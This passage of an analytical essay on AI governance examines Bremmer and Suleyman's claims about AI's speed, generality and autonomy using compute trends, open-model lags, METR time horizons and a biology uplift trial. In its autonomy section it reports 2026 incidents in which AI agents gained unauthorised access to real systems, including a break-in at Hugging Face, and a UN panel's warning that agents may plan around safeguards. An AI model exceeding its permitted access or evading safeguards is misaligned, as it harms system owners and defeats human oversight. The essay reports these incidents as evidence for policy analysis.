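The other results were a little better for AI. At growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days earlier. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the data and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI making novices somewhat less successful to AI more than doubling their chances.

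The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It can't rule out a moderate effect, though a very large one looks unlikely.

The participants' records suggest why the models helped so little. They often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not notice such errors. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. More skilled users might have got more out of the same models.

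The trial took place between June and August 2025, so it included no models from 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating its results as a worst-case estimate. The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would stop many novices whatever model they used. It tested only novices, but a trained biologist could catch a model's mistakes and might gain much more from it. A small group that wanted to cause a pandemic would presumably try to recruit a trained biologist.

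The trial is good evidence against the claim that chatbots had made it easy for untrained people to build viruses by mid-2025, but weak evidence about late 2026. A trial of this size could also easily miss a small increase in a low success rate, which would matter if Bostrom is right about how much damage one success could do.

### Hyper-evolution: compute and capability

The political scientist Ian Bremmer and Suleyman quantified hyper-evolution in *The AI power paradox* (2023). They claimed that the training compute of the most powerful models had grown tenfold every year for ten years, and that the leading models used "five billion times" as much as those of a decade earlier. They repeated the tenfold claim in the IMF's *Building Blocks for AI Governance* (2023). The two figures differ by a factor of two, since tenfold annual growth for ten years would multiply compute by ten billion.

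Both are probably too high. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated in November), training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (range fourfold to sixfold). Fivefold growth for ten years is a factor of about 10 million, which is one five-hundredth of Bremmer and Suleyman's figure. This comparison isn't entirely fair to them, because Epoch AI's rate starts in 2020 and growth may have been faster in some earlier years. The ten-year total also depends heavily on which 2013 model one starts from.

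Growth since the essay came out is a cleaner check. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2×10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Epoch's largest estimate for any training run is about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Training compute therefore grew about 24-fold in 28 months. Tenfold yearly growth would have produced a more than 200-fold increase, and fivefold yearly growth about a 43-fold increase. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and some company may have trained a larger model in secret, but an error large enough to make the tenfold rate correct seems unlikely.

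Even at the lower rate of fivefold a year, training compute doubles every 5.2 months, whereas the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years. If training compute is the right measure, the corrected rate still easily qualifies as hyper-evolution.

But much of this growth comes from spending. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training has risen about 3.5 times a year, while the computing performance that a dollar buys has risen by 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives roughly the fivefold growth in compute, although the figures may cover different periods. Chips are improving at close to the traditional pace, with performance per dollar doubling every 1.7 years. The number of chips that companies are willing to buy is more unusual, and it depends on investors, who can change their minds, as much as on the technology.

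Growth in training compute also faces practical limits. Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth since 2018, but Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and that developers may reach this limit around 2027. Leading companies have also expanded faster than the world's total supply of AI compute. Epoch AI explains that they can't do this indefinitely, because once they hold most of the supply, their growth will depend more on total chip production. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5 times a year, down from roughly six times in 2023. Developers could respond by using more chips in each run, and Epoch AI still expects the main trends to continue through 2030.

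Compute is only an input, and a government cares more about what the models can do. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. The original GPT-4 scored 126, GPT-5 (August 2025) 150, and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) 166. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The rate for models without this ability is about six points a year.

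The index therefore supports the claim that progress sped up in 2024 and has stayed fast. It doesn't show continual acceleration, because the recent rise has been roughly a straight line. But a straight line doesn't prove that progress is slow, because the index has no natural unit. Nobody can say whether the ten points from 150 to 160 make more or less practical difference than the ten from 130 to 140.

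### How quickly open models catch up

Bremmer and Suleyman also predicted that open versions of large language models would probably appear two or three years after leading companies had spent hundreds of millions of dollars developing the originals. They overestimated the delay. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

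Other estimates of the lag are somewhat higher, especially for hacking. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with earlier closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test in which models reason about assembling IKEA furniture from photographs of partly assembled pieces.

| Source | What it measured | Lag of open-weight models |
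|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | General capability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, after June 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The lag in hacking may be shrinking, since AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for earlier open-weight models. But a lag of a few months can still mean a large gap in ability. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, found GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

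The four-month figure may also be a little low. The average gap between open and closed models was eight points on the Capabilities Index, which would take about seven months to close at 14 points a year. Public tests may also overstate the abilities of some models, because developers can tune a model to tests they have already seen. Even so, no estimate in the table is close to two years.

Open-weight developers can catch up with the leaders using less computing power. In Epoch AI's data, the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 scores 148, close to GPT-5's 150, and came out less than six months later. The Chinese company Moonshot trained it with an estimated 5.8×10²⁴ FLOP, about one-eleventh of the speculative estimate for GPT-5. A limit on compute would therefore restrict the leading developers more than those behind them.

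If a company discovers that its new model has a dangerous ability, it can restrict access, but on recent trends others may be able to download a similar model within months. Policies that rely on closed models may therefore give defenders only months to prepare. Defenders can use that time to repair software, but it is usually much too short to develop a new vaccine or pass most legislation.

### Omni-use and uneven ability

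"Omni-use" can mean that people can try AI on almost any task, or that AI does almost any task well. The first is clearly true of a system that accepts any text or image, but we can infer little from it about what happens next. Researchers test something closer to the second by giving the same model exams in many fields. CAISI, for example, tests models in hacking, mathematics, software engineering, and science and general knowledge. Epoch AI publishes a general index and separate ones for some of these fields.

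The results do show breadth. A single index of ability is useful only if models that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, and the leading models do score highly in several fields. Scientists now acknowledge language models in 17% of biology preprints, almost as often as specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Electricity is useful in biology too, but scientists can ask a language model for help with problems as different as studying a protein and proving a theorem.

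Performance is still uneven. GPT-6 Astra has the highest general score on Epoch AI's index and a record 170 in mathematics, but its 164 in software engineering is behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. That three-point gap may not mean much, because the uncertainty range around a model's general score often spans about ten points. The biology trial is a clearer example, because the models had done very well on written tests of laboratory knowledge but often gave novices the wrong DNA sequences.

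A measure of breadth also depends on how reliable a model must be. A programmer who can check the output may accept a model that succeeds half the time, while a hospital may need one that succeeds 99 times in 100. The same model could be useful for thousands of tasks by the programmer's standard and for very few by the hospital's, so "almost any purpose" has no definite meaning until someone sets the standard. Breadth tests also leave out most work that an examiner cannot mark on a computer, such as keeping cells alive.

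Because a model's abilities are uneven, a regulator can't infer from its general score that it is harmless in biology or dangerous in hacking, so the regulator has to test each field separately. The regulator also can't rely on a weakness lasting. On the furniture test, the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. If a rule exempts a use because AI is bad at it, officials need to repeat the test every few months.

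### Autonomy and METR's time horizons

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has the best-known measure of how much a system can do alone. It collects tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to finish each one. It then gives the tasks to an AI agent and sees which ones the agent completes. Agents usually succeed at tasks that take people a few minutes and fail more often as the tasks get longer. METR fits a curve to these results to find the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it would succeed half the time.

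The curve gives an agent's chance of success as 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the agent's horizon, and b measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If b were 1, an agent with a horizon of 16 hours would succeed 80% of the time on four-hour tasks and 20% of the time on 64-hour tasks. An agent with a long horizon can therefore still fail often at much shorter tasks.

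A horizon is the time a person would need to do the agent's task. The agent may take far less or far more time, so the horizon doesn't measure how long it can run without help.

METR estimated a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Four doublings in little more than a year strongly support Suleyman's claim that systems are becoming more autonomous, at least in software.

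METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current collection has too few tasks that long. When an agent completes nearly all the tasks, the task length at which it would succeed half the time lies beyond most of the data, so one or two extra successes can move the estimate by many hours. The figure for Mythos Preview is best read as a minimum, and it can't show whether growth has since sped up or slowed down. Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to make because skilled people must spend days or weeks on each one to establish how long it takes.

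The time horizon also measures a system's ability, not its independence. An agent with a 16-hour horizon has little autonomy in practice if a company requires a person to approve every step. The horizon is closer to a measure of how much autonomy an owner could usefully give a system, while graded scales of autonomy are meant to describe how much the owner has given it.

Events in the summer of 2026 provided a different kind of evidence. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. That month, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. In all these cases, the agents were being tested, and their developers had not meant them to reach outside systems.

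These incidents are better evidence for Suleyman's worry about autonomy than any time horizon is, because the systems did something their owners did not want. They don't show how often this happens, since calculating a rate requires knowing how many tests ended without trouble. The number of incidents also depends on how well testers seal off the agents, so a rise could come from careless testing or from more capable models. Outside inspectors could check that an agent is sealed off before a test begins, even if they couldn't measure its autonomy.

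## From features to rules: the argument of "The AI Power Paradox"

Bremmer and Suleyman published *The AI Power Paradox* in *Foreign Affairs* in August 2023, shortly before *The Coming Wave* came out. The book mainly explains why AI is hard to contain, and the essay starts from much the same description of AI and tries to work out which rules and institutions the world needs. The paradox is that AI creates problems for governments and, because it improves so fast, makes those problems steadily harder to solve.

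The description keeps three of the book's four features (speed, generality and autonomy) but replaces asymmetry with two narrower claims: that people can copy AI models easily and cheaply, and that the damage AI might do has no obvious limit. Bremmer and Suleyman add two facts about politics. A handful of companies control the technology, and the United States and China each want to get ahead of the other. These facts could change while the technology stayed the same, so any rule that relies on them needs separate evidence.

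### Five principles and their missing premises

Bremmer and Suleyman derive five principles for governing AI, and their later article for the IMF ties the principles more explicitly to AI's features. Each step from feature to principle needs a further premise, which they mostly leave unstated.

| Claim about AI | Principle | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Its harms may be enormous and irreversible | Precautionary: prevent harm before it happens | Waiting costs less than the harm it avoids, and developers can show that a system is safe |
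| It improves fast and unpredictably | Agile: keep revising the rules | Officials can revise rules quickly without making them worse |
| A few companies control and understand it | Inclusive: companies attend summits and sign agreements | Companies inside the process help more than they distort it |
| Anyone can copy it, and one bad model can do great harm | Impermeable: leave no gaps | A few actors outside the rules can undo most of the benefit |
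| It has many uses and many kinds of risk | Targeted: use a different tool for each risk | Officials can tell the risks apart in advance |

The argument for precaution is that AI has an "asymmetric" balance of risk and reward, meaning that the worst outcomes are worse than the best ones are good. This differs from the asymmetry in Suleyman's book, which concerns small groups with large effects. Bremmer and Suleyman conclude that developers should have to prove a system safe above some reasonable threshold. Drug companies already have to do something similar, but they can run clinical trials. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, believes that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm. If he is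 right, a strict burden of proof amounts to a ban. The effect of a looser one depends entirely on where officials set the threshold, and the essay gives no method for setting it.

Fast progress makes agility necessary for only some rules. A legal limit on training compute may be out of date within a year or two, but a law that makes companies pay for damage their AI agents do could remain useful for many generations of models. Fast progress is therefore also a reason to write rules that don't need frequent revision.

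The inclusive principle is the most contentious, partly because Suleyman was running an AI company, Inflection AI, when he proposed it. He and Bremmer believe that the world is becoming "technopolar", with technology companies holding the kind of power in their own domains that only states used to have. They want companies to sign international agreements, though states would keep a final veto. One World Trust's *Beyond the Paradox*, a mostly favourable reply to the essay, warns that this role for companies could give them undue influence. Regulators can also get information from companies without treating them as parties to a treaty. Bremmer and Suleyman model one of their proposed institutions on the Financial Stability Board, whose members they list as central bankers, finance ministries and regulators, but not banks.

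States have also turned out to have more power over the companies than "technopolar" suggests. In November 2026, the American government tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the best Nvidia chip Chinese buyers could get, even with a licence, was the second-tier H200. Nvidia is among the most powerful companies in AI, and a government department decides what it may sell. Bremmer and Suleyman could reply that governments find it easier to block a sale than to understand a model.

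Targeting requires some agreement about what the risks are. In GZERO Media's *Can we govern AI before it's too late?*, Bremmer writes that he worries most about people misusing AI tools, while others fear a system that escapes human control. This disagreement matters a great deal if each risk needs its own policy tool, although Bremmer says it doesn't really matter because we should prepare for the worst anyway. For example, checking customers' identities may stop a criminal from using a model, but it does nothing about a model that misbehaves for an honest customer.

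None of the five principles is specifically about autonomy. Bremmer and Suleyman describe systems that pursue goals with little human oversight, and predict that some may improve themselves, but no principle requires that people be able to stop such a system. By 2026, political leaders were putting human control near the top of their statements. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control at all times, and twenty governments signed a declaration in September with a similar demand.

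### What the combination adds

Bremmer and Suleyman concede that earlier technologies had some of AI's characteristics, but claim that AI is "the first to combine them all". They contrast it with cars and aircraft, whose worst failures are individual accidents, and with chemical and nuclear weapons, which are difficult and expensive to make. Ordinary software is a closer comparison, as it was for the book's four features. Bremmer and Suleyman distinguish AI from older digital technologies by arguing that those don't help to create themselves, and that few people expected Twitter to transform the global economy. AI's role in creating itself was largely a forecast in 2023, so their claim that AI was the first depended partly on a prediction.

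Being the first to combine several features also proves very little, since almost any invention is the first to combine some list of features. The microwave oven was probably the first machine with a timer, a turntable and a magnetron, and ordinary product law was enough to regulate it. A new combination justifies new institutions only if the features make one another's effects worse. Bremmer and Suleyman claim that any one feature would challenge traditional governance and that together they make it "hopelessly inadequate", but they don't work out how the features interact.

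Speed and generality seem to multiply each other. Suppose a regulator has to review every field in which a technology might be dangerous, and repeat each review when it goes out of date. A general technology with 20 such fields needs two reviews a year if each review stays valid for ten years. A narrow technology with one such field also needs two a year if each review stays valid for six months. A technology with 20 fields and six-month reviews needs 40 a year. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how two manageable problems can combine into a much larger one. The regulator may also not know which 20 fields to review, because a new model can have abilities that its developer did not expect.

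Asymmetry is more dangerous when copying is easy. If a model would let one user in a million cause a disaster, a disaster is very unlikely when ten people have the model, but we should expect about ten disasters when ten million people download it. In March 2023, Meta's Llama-1 leaked onto the internet within days of its release. The model was easy to copy but not very asymmetric, because it could not do much damage. Stolen uranium is the opposite case, since it is extremely dangerous but the thief cannot duplicate it.

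Autonomy leaves people less time to correct a mistake, especially when a system works quickly. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in. A person reading one every ten seconds would need eight days without sleep to get through them. The UN panel studied the case and, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, warned that a failure in one local system can now spread rapidly across organisations and borders. The panel also thinks speed is only part of the problem, because agents may learn to understand safeguards and plan around them.

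Some interactions help regulators. Developers can copy a repair as easily as a criminal can copy a model, and a company that runs a closed model can correct it for every customer at once. A general technology can also help inspect itself, for example by reading those 70,000 messages. Forty reviews a year would burden a small agency, but a large one could do them. So the interactions justify larger and faster regulators, and perhaps some new powers, but they don't show that existing forms of governance are hopeless.

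### The "weakest link", with numbers

Bremmer and Suleyman contrast AI with climate change, where every country's efforts add to the total. They argue that AI safety is only as good as the worst-governed country, company or technology, because a single "breakout" model could do untold damage.

This is worrying because the chance of a serious failure grows with the number of actors. Suppose n actors, such as companies or governments, each have a dangerous model and a probability p of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that nobody fails is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one actor does is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

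| Number of actors | At least one failure, if each has a 1% chance | At least one failure, if each has a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 63.2% |

An actor that looks safe on its own can therefore belong to a group that is very likely to produce a failure. Adding years has the same effect as adding actors, so ten actors that each have a 1% annual risk have a 63.4% chance of at least one failure over ten years. The table also shows that making every actor ten times safer reduces the group's risk about as much as having a tenth as many actors.

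However, the calculation does not support the demand for rules without gaps. Suppose that regulation reduces an actor's annual risk from 1% to 0.1%. Among 100 actors, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 63.4% with no regulation, 9.5% if regulation covers everyone, and 17.3% if it covers only 90 of them. Bremmer and Suleyman write that there is "little use" in regulating AI in some countries if others leave it unregulated, but in this example most of the benefit remains even though ten actors are unregulated. They also worry that companies will move to wherever the rules are weakest. If 20 of the 90 regulated actors moved out of reach of the rules, the chance would rise to 31%, still less than half of what it was without regulation.

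Their claim is right when one outsider is far more dangerous than everyone else. If 99 actors each have a 0.1% risk of failure and one reckless actor has a 50% risk, the chance of at least one failure is about 55%, and making the other 99 perfectly safe would reduce it only to 50%. In that case, governments should concentrate on the reckless actor. An airtight system would cover that actor too, but it would also spend money on 99 others who add little risk.

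Independence is a doubtful assumption because many organisations use the same few models. If 100 hospitals rely on one model with a hidden flaw, they may all fail together or not at all. The average is still one failure per hundred hospitals each year, but it now comes from a 1% annual chance that all hundred fail at once. Independent failures would usually come one or two at a time.

The weakest-link model fits harms in which a single failure can hurt everyone. An engineered virus is the clearest case, since it spreads by itself from wherever it starts. Publishing the weights of a truly dangerous model is another.

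Many of the harms Bremmer and Suleyman list add up gradually, as carbon emissions do. Examples are misinformation that erodes trust, discriminatory decisions and the loss of millions of jobs. If 100 employers of similar size use a biased hiring program and regulators correct 90 of them, about nine-tenths of the harm disappears, and the other ten employers cannot bring it back. Hacking is a mixed case. A typical ransomware attack hurts one organisation, so the total harm is roughly the sum of the attacks, but a self-spreading program like WannaCry can do worldwide damage from a single release. For harms that add up, the benefit of partial regulation is proportional to how much it covers, and pursuing the last few offenders is often a waste of money.

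### Where the principles conflict

Precaution and agility are both responses to the unpredictability of AI, but they can lead to opposite decisions. A cautious regulator would hold back a new model until it had passed long tests, while an agile one might allow the release, watch what happened and adjust the rules. If the tests took six months, an open-weight model of similar ability might appear before they ended, given the recent average lag of about four months. One sensible compromise is to require strict approval where the harm would be irreversible and use lighter, revisable rules elsewhere. But officials would need to know in advance which harms are irreversible, and Bremmer and Suleyman base their case for precaution on "radical uncertainty" about this.

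Airtight coverage is also hard to combine with targeting. A targeted regime leaves harmless uses alone, but a model that a company sells for writing recipes may also be able to write malicious software, so exempting that use would leave the model unregulated. Regulators could avoid this by applying strict rules to the few most capable models, whatever they are sold for, and largely ignoring the others. That would work until cheaper models gained the same abilities. Regulators would then have to either leave a gap or cover thousands of small developers. One World Trust complains that the essay never makes clear how governance without gaps would come about, and suggests an overarching convention like the one on the law of the sea.

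A deeper conflict concerns who has the power. Bremmer and Suleyman think a few companies may keep their lead, or many small players may overtake them as open models spread. Either way, they write, the AI revolution will happen outside government. But the two outcomes need different remedies. Governments can summon five dominant companies to a meeting, though those companies might become too powerful. They can't do the same with ten million people running their own copies, any one of whom might do something terrible. Restricting open-weight models reduces the danger from individuals but increases the danger that a few companies become too powerful.

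This trade-off also divides countries. According to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), Xi has promoted open-source AI to developing countries as an alternative to expensive Western systems. For a government without its own frontier developer, an airtight regime could mean permanent dependence on foreign companies. The essay acknowledges that most countries will depend on a few rich corporations and states for access, but its proposals for open-source AI are about restricting dangerous models.

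### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described a more general difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. When few people owned cars, for example, a government could easily have restricted them, but hardly anyone foresaw suburbs where life without a car is almost impossible. Once people lived in those suburbs, the problem was obvious, but restricting cars had become much harder.

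The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (July 2026) applies nearly the same idea to AI: by the time the evidence that policymakers need is clear, it may be too late to act on it. UNRIC's *AI explained*, a guide from the UN's information office for western Europe, gives a different reason for haste: the technology may have moved on before enough evidence exists. Governments need faster measurement if evidence goes out of date, but if people become dependent on a technology, faster measurement helps only if someone acts on the results while change is still easy.

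Bremmer and Suleyman take an extreme view of the dilemma, warning that governments that don't catch up soon may never catch up. Rapid progress shortens the time in which governments can act easily, but it also brings evidence sooner. In 2023, Bremmer and Suleyman could only predict systems with some autonomy. Three years later, officials could study real break-ins by AI agents. Companies also replace their models every few months, so withdrawing one model may cause little disruption even as society comes to depend more on AI in general.

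Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can easily reverse. This is more precise than a general principle of precaution because it separates closed models, which a developer can withdraw if they prove dangerous, from published weights, which no one can withdraw. Someone who follows Collingridge could therefore allow quick releases of closed models but insist on long tests before anyone publishes the weights. The drawback is that this concentrates power in a few companies, which may itself be hard to reverse.

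### What became of the three institutions

Bremmer and Suleyman want their principles to guide at least three new international institutions: a scientific panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), an arrangement to prevent an arms race between the United States and China, and a "Geotechnology Stability Board" to deal with crises.

"The AI Power Paradox" justifies the panel by arguing that governments can't make good policy if they disagree about what AI is and what harm it could do. This assumes the disagreement is mostly about facts, but a scientific report can't settle a dispute over which country should lead in AI.

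A body much like the one proposed in "The AI Power Paradox" now exists. According to the UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, the General Assembly created the panel in 2025 with a strictly scientific, non-political mandate. The panel's next annual report is due in time for an international meeting in May 2027. One World Trust had warned that a panel on AI would need to report more often than the IPCC does, and the UN panel partly addresses this by publishing short briefs between its annual reports. The first brief, in September 2026, covered the Hugging Face break-in about two months after it happened, which is quick for an international scientific body.

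The essay's proposal for an arms-race arrangement is hard to reconcile with its description of the rivalry. Bremmer and Suleyman write that both powers see AI as a zero-sum game. In a truly zero-sum game, anything that helps one player hurts the other equally, so there is no agreement that both would want. The proposal can therefore work only if the two governments are partly wrong about the game. Bremmer and Suleyman give a plausible reason to think they are, since neither government wants criminals or uncontrolled systems to threaten its authority. That shared interest gives them a basis for cooperating against third parties and preventing accidents, but little reason to slow their own progress.

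Events in 2026 fit this fairly well. In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements; the American one calls the subject "super intelligence" and the Chinese one calls it AI. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A few days later, the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. The essay had proposed third-party monitoring of chips and data centres, which would be far more intrusive than any of these measures. In the same week, the United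 States tightened its chip restrictions, and Donald Trump told other leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Airtight global rules look unlikely while the country with the leading developers takes that position.

The Geotechnology Stability Board would respond to AI crises as financial authorities respond to banking crises. This would work only if someone could stop a crisis after it had begun. A central bank can often stop a run by lending to the bank, but no regulator has an equivalent remedy for a dangerous model that people have already downloaded. Bremmer and Suleyman would give the board authority to have such a model taken down, which would slow new downloads but leave existing copies in use.

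The board would also need governments to treat AI as a technical matter. Eurasia Group, Bremmer's consultancy, describes this kind of governance as "above" geopolitics. Finance ministries can cooperate because a global banking crisis hurts most of them. But the essay describes supremacy in AI as a strategic objective of every government that can compete, so a model's country of origin might see a decision to take it down as an attack by a rival.

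The closest equivalent to the board appears to be a proposal in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It asks UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when models pass certain capability levels. Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had signed it by 21 September. Neither the United States nor China had signed, so the institution would begin without the two countries whose companies train most of the models it is meant to control.

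## AI as a general-purpose technology

Bremmer and Suleyman treat AI's generality mainly as a problem for regulators. Economists became interested in generality because a few very general inventions, such as steam power and electricity, seem to have made whole economies richer for decades. They call these inventions general-purpose technologies. If AI is one of them, the history of the others is evidence about what effects AI will have and how long they will take.

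Most inventions don't have the lasting effects of a general-purpose technology. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as an example. Productivity (output per hour of work) grew faster while light bulbs were spreading. The extra growth stopped once everyone had them, though people stayed richer than before.

### Three criteria and a feedback loop

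The standard definition comes from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, which the Journal of Econometrics published in 1995. A general-purpose technology meets three criteria:

- Many sectors of the economy use it.
- It keeps improving.
- It prompts complementary inventions in the sectors that use it.

Computer chips are a good example of a general-purpose technology. Carmakers used them to build electronic engine controls. These controls are complementary inventions because they are useless without chips and make chips more valuable. The carmakers' purchases gave chip companies a reason to improve their chips, and better chips gave carmakers a reason to invent more electronics.

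This loop can stall because neither side receives all the benefits of its own work. Suppose an AI developer could spend $10 million to improve how well its model reads medical records. The developer would earn $7 million from extra sales, and hospitals would save $6 million. The improvement is worth $13 million in total, but the developer would lose $3 million, so it doesn't invest. The hospitals could spend $10 million to reorganise their records so that a model can read them. This would save them $7 million and earn the developer $6 million, so they don't invest either. If both had invested, each would have received $13 million for the $10 million it spent.

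The two investments may also make each other more valuable. If each side's gain rose from $7 million to $11 million once the other had invested, each would be willing to invest as long as it expected the other to. But whoever invested alone would still lose money, so both might wait indefinitely.

A developer and a single hospital group could solve this with a contract, but a developer can't sign contracts with thousands of future users, many of whom haven't yet thought of a use for the technology. Economists therefore see a case for public support. A government can subsidise research or promise to buy the product, as the American military and space programmes did with early integrated circuits.

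### Twenty-four technologies

Suleyman and Bhaskar cite a count of 24 general-purpose technologies, which comes from *Economic Transformations* (2005), by the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar. The three economists define a general-purpose technology as a single recognisable technology that starts with much room for improvement and eventually is widely used, has many uses and has many effects on other technologies.

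| Rough period | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Before 1400 | Domestication of plants, domestication of animals, smelting of ore, wheel, writing, bronze, iron, waterwheel |
| 1400 to 1800 | Three-masted sailing ship, printing, steam engine, factory system |
| 1800 to 1900 | Railway, iron steamship, internal combustion engine, electricity |
| Since 1900 | Motor vehicle, aeroplane, mass production, computer, lean production, internet, biotechnology, nanotechnology |

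The list covers more than technology in the usual sense. The factory system, mass production and lean production are ways of organising work, and nanotechnology was largely a forecast in 2005.

The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) also lists the discipline of chemical engineering, which is not among the 24. Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence’s New Clothes?*, note that researchers have also given the label to carbon nanotubes, 3D printing and a technique for recombining DNA. The category's boundaries are therefore vague, and it is much easier to say that electricity belongs in it after a century of use than it would have been in 1890.

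### Why the benefits of electricity took forty years

The economic historian Paul David compared electric motors with computers in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Companies opened the first central power stations in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They took about two more decades to reach half.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. Builders gave the factory several floors to keep the machines close to the engine. The shafts had to keep turning even when only a few machines were in use.

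Many of the first factories to adopt electricity simply replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts that drove the machines. This saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then build lighter, single-storey factories, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this required new buildings and new habits, and owners with usable old factories had little reason to replace them. David attributed roughly half of the acceleration in American manufacturing productivity in the 1920s to the growth of electric motors.

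If AI follows the same pattern as electricity, a company that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is like a factory owner who installed an electric motor but kept the shafts built for steam power. We can't use the comparison to predict how long the delay will be, though, because much of the delay with electricity came from buildings that lasted for decades, while companies replace software every few years and can use AI through their existing internet connections.

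Historical comparisons also suffer from selection bias. We study electricity because its benefits eventually arrived. A technology that disappointed people for 20 years and never recovered wouldn't be on a list of general-purpose technologies, so we can't use the history of successful ones to estimate how likely a disappointing technology is to recover.

### The productivity J-curve

In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain part of the delay as a problem of measurement. A firm that adopts a new technology has to retrain its staff, redesign its procedures and put its data in order. This work is an investment because its benefits come later, but official statistics mostly count the workers' time as a cost without counting what they produced with it.

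A hypothetical firm has 100 workers, each of whom makes one unit a year. For two years, ten of them stop production to reorganise the firm around AI. The ten then return to production, and the 100 workers together make 112 units a year.

| Period | Recorded output | Unrecorded investment | Productivity as recorded | Productivity with the investment counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
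| Years 1 and 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Year 3 onwards | 112 | 0 | 112 | 110 |

Productivity here means output relative to all the firm's inputs, including its past investments. The last figure is 110 because the firm put 20 units' worth of work into the reorganisation. If an investment normally returns 10% a year, two of the 12 extra units are the return on that work, and only ten are a gain in productivity. The recorded figure is therefore too low at first and slightly too high later. On a graph, it dips and then climbs in a J shape.

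Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson looked for this effect in computers, using share prices to estimate the unrecorded investment. If a dollar of computer equipment is associated with far more than a dollar of extra market value, the difference presumably reflects the training and procedures that accompany the equipment. They calculated that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official measure. The method depends on investors valuing companies roughly correctly, because a bubble in technology shares would look like a large unrecorded investment.

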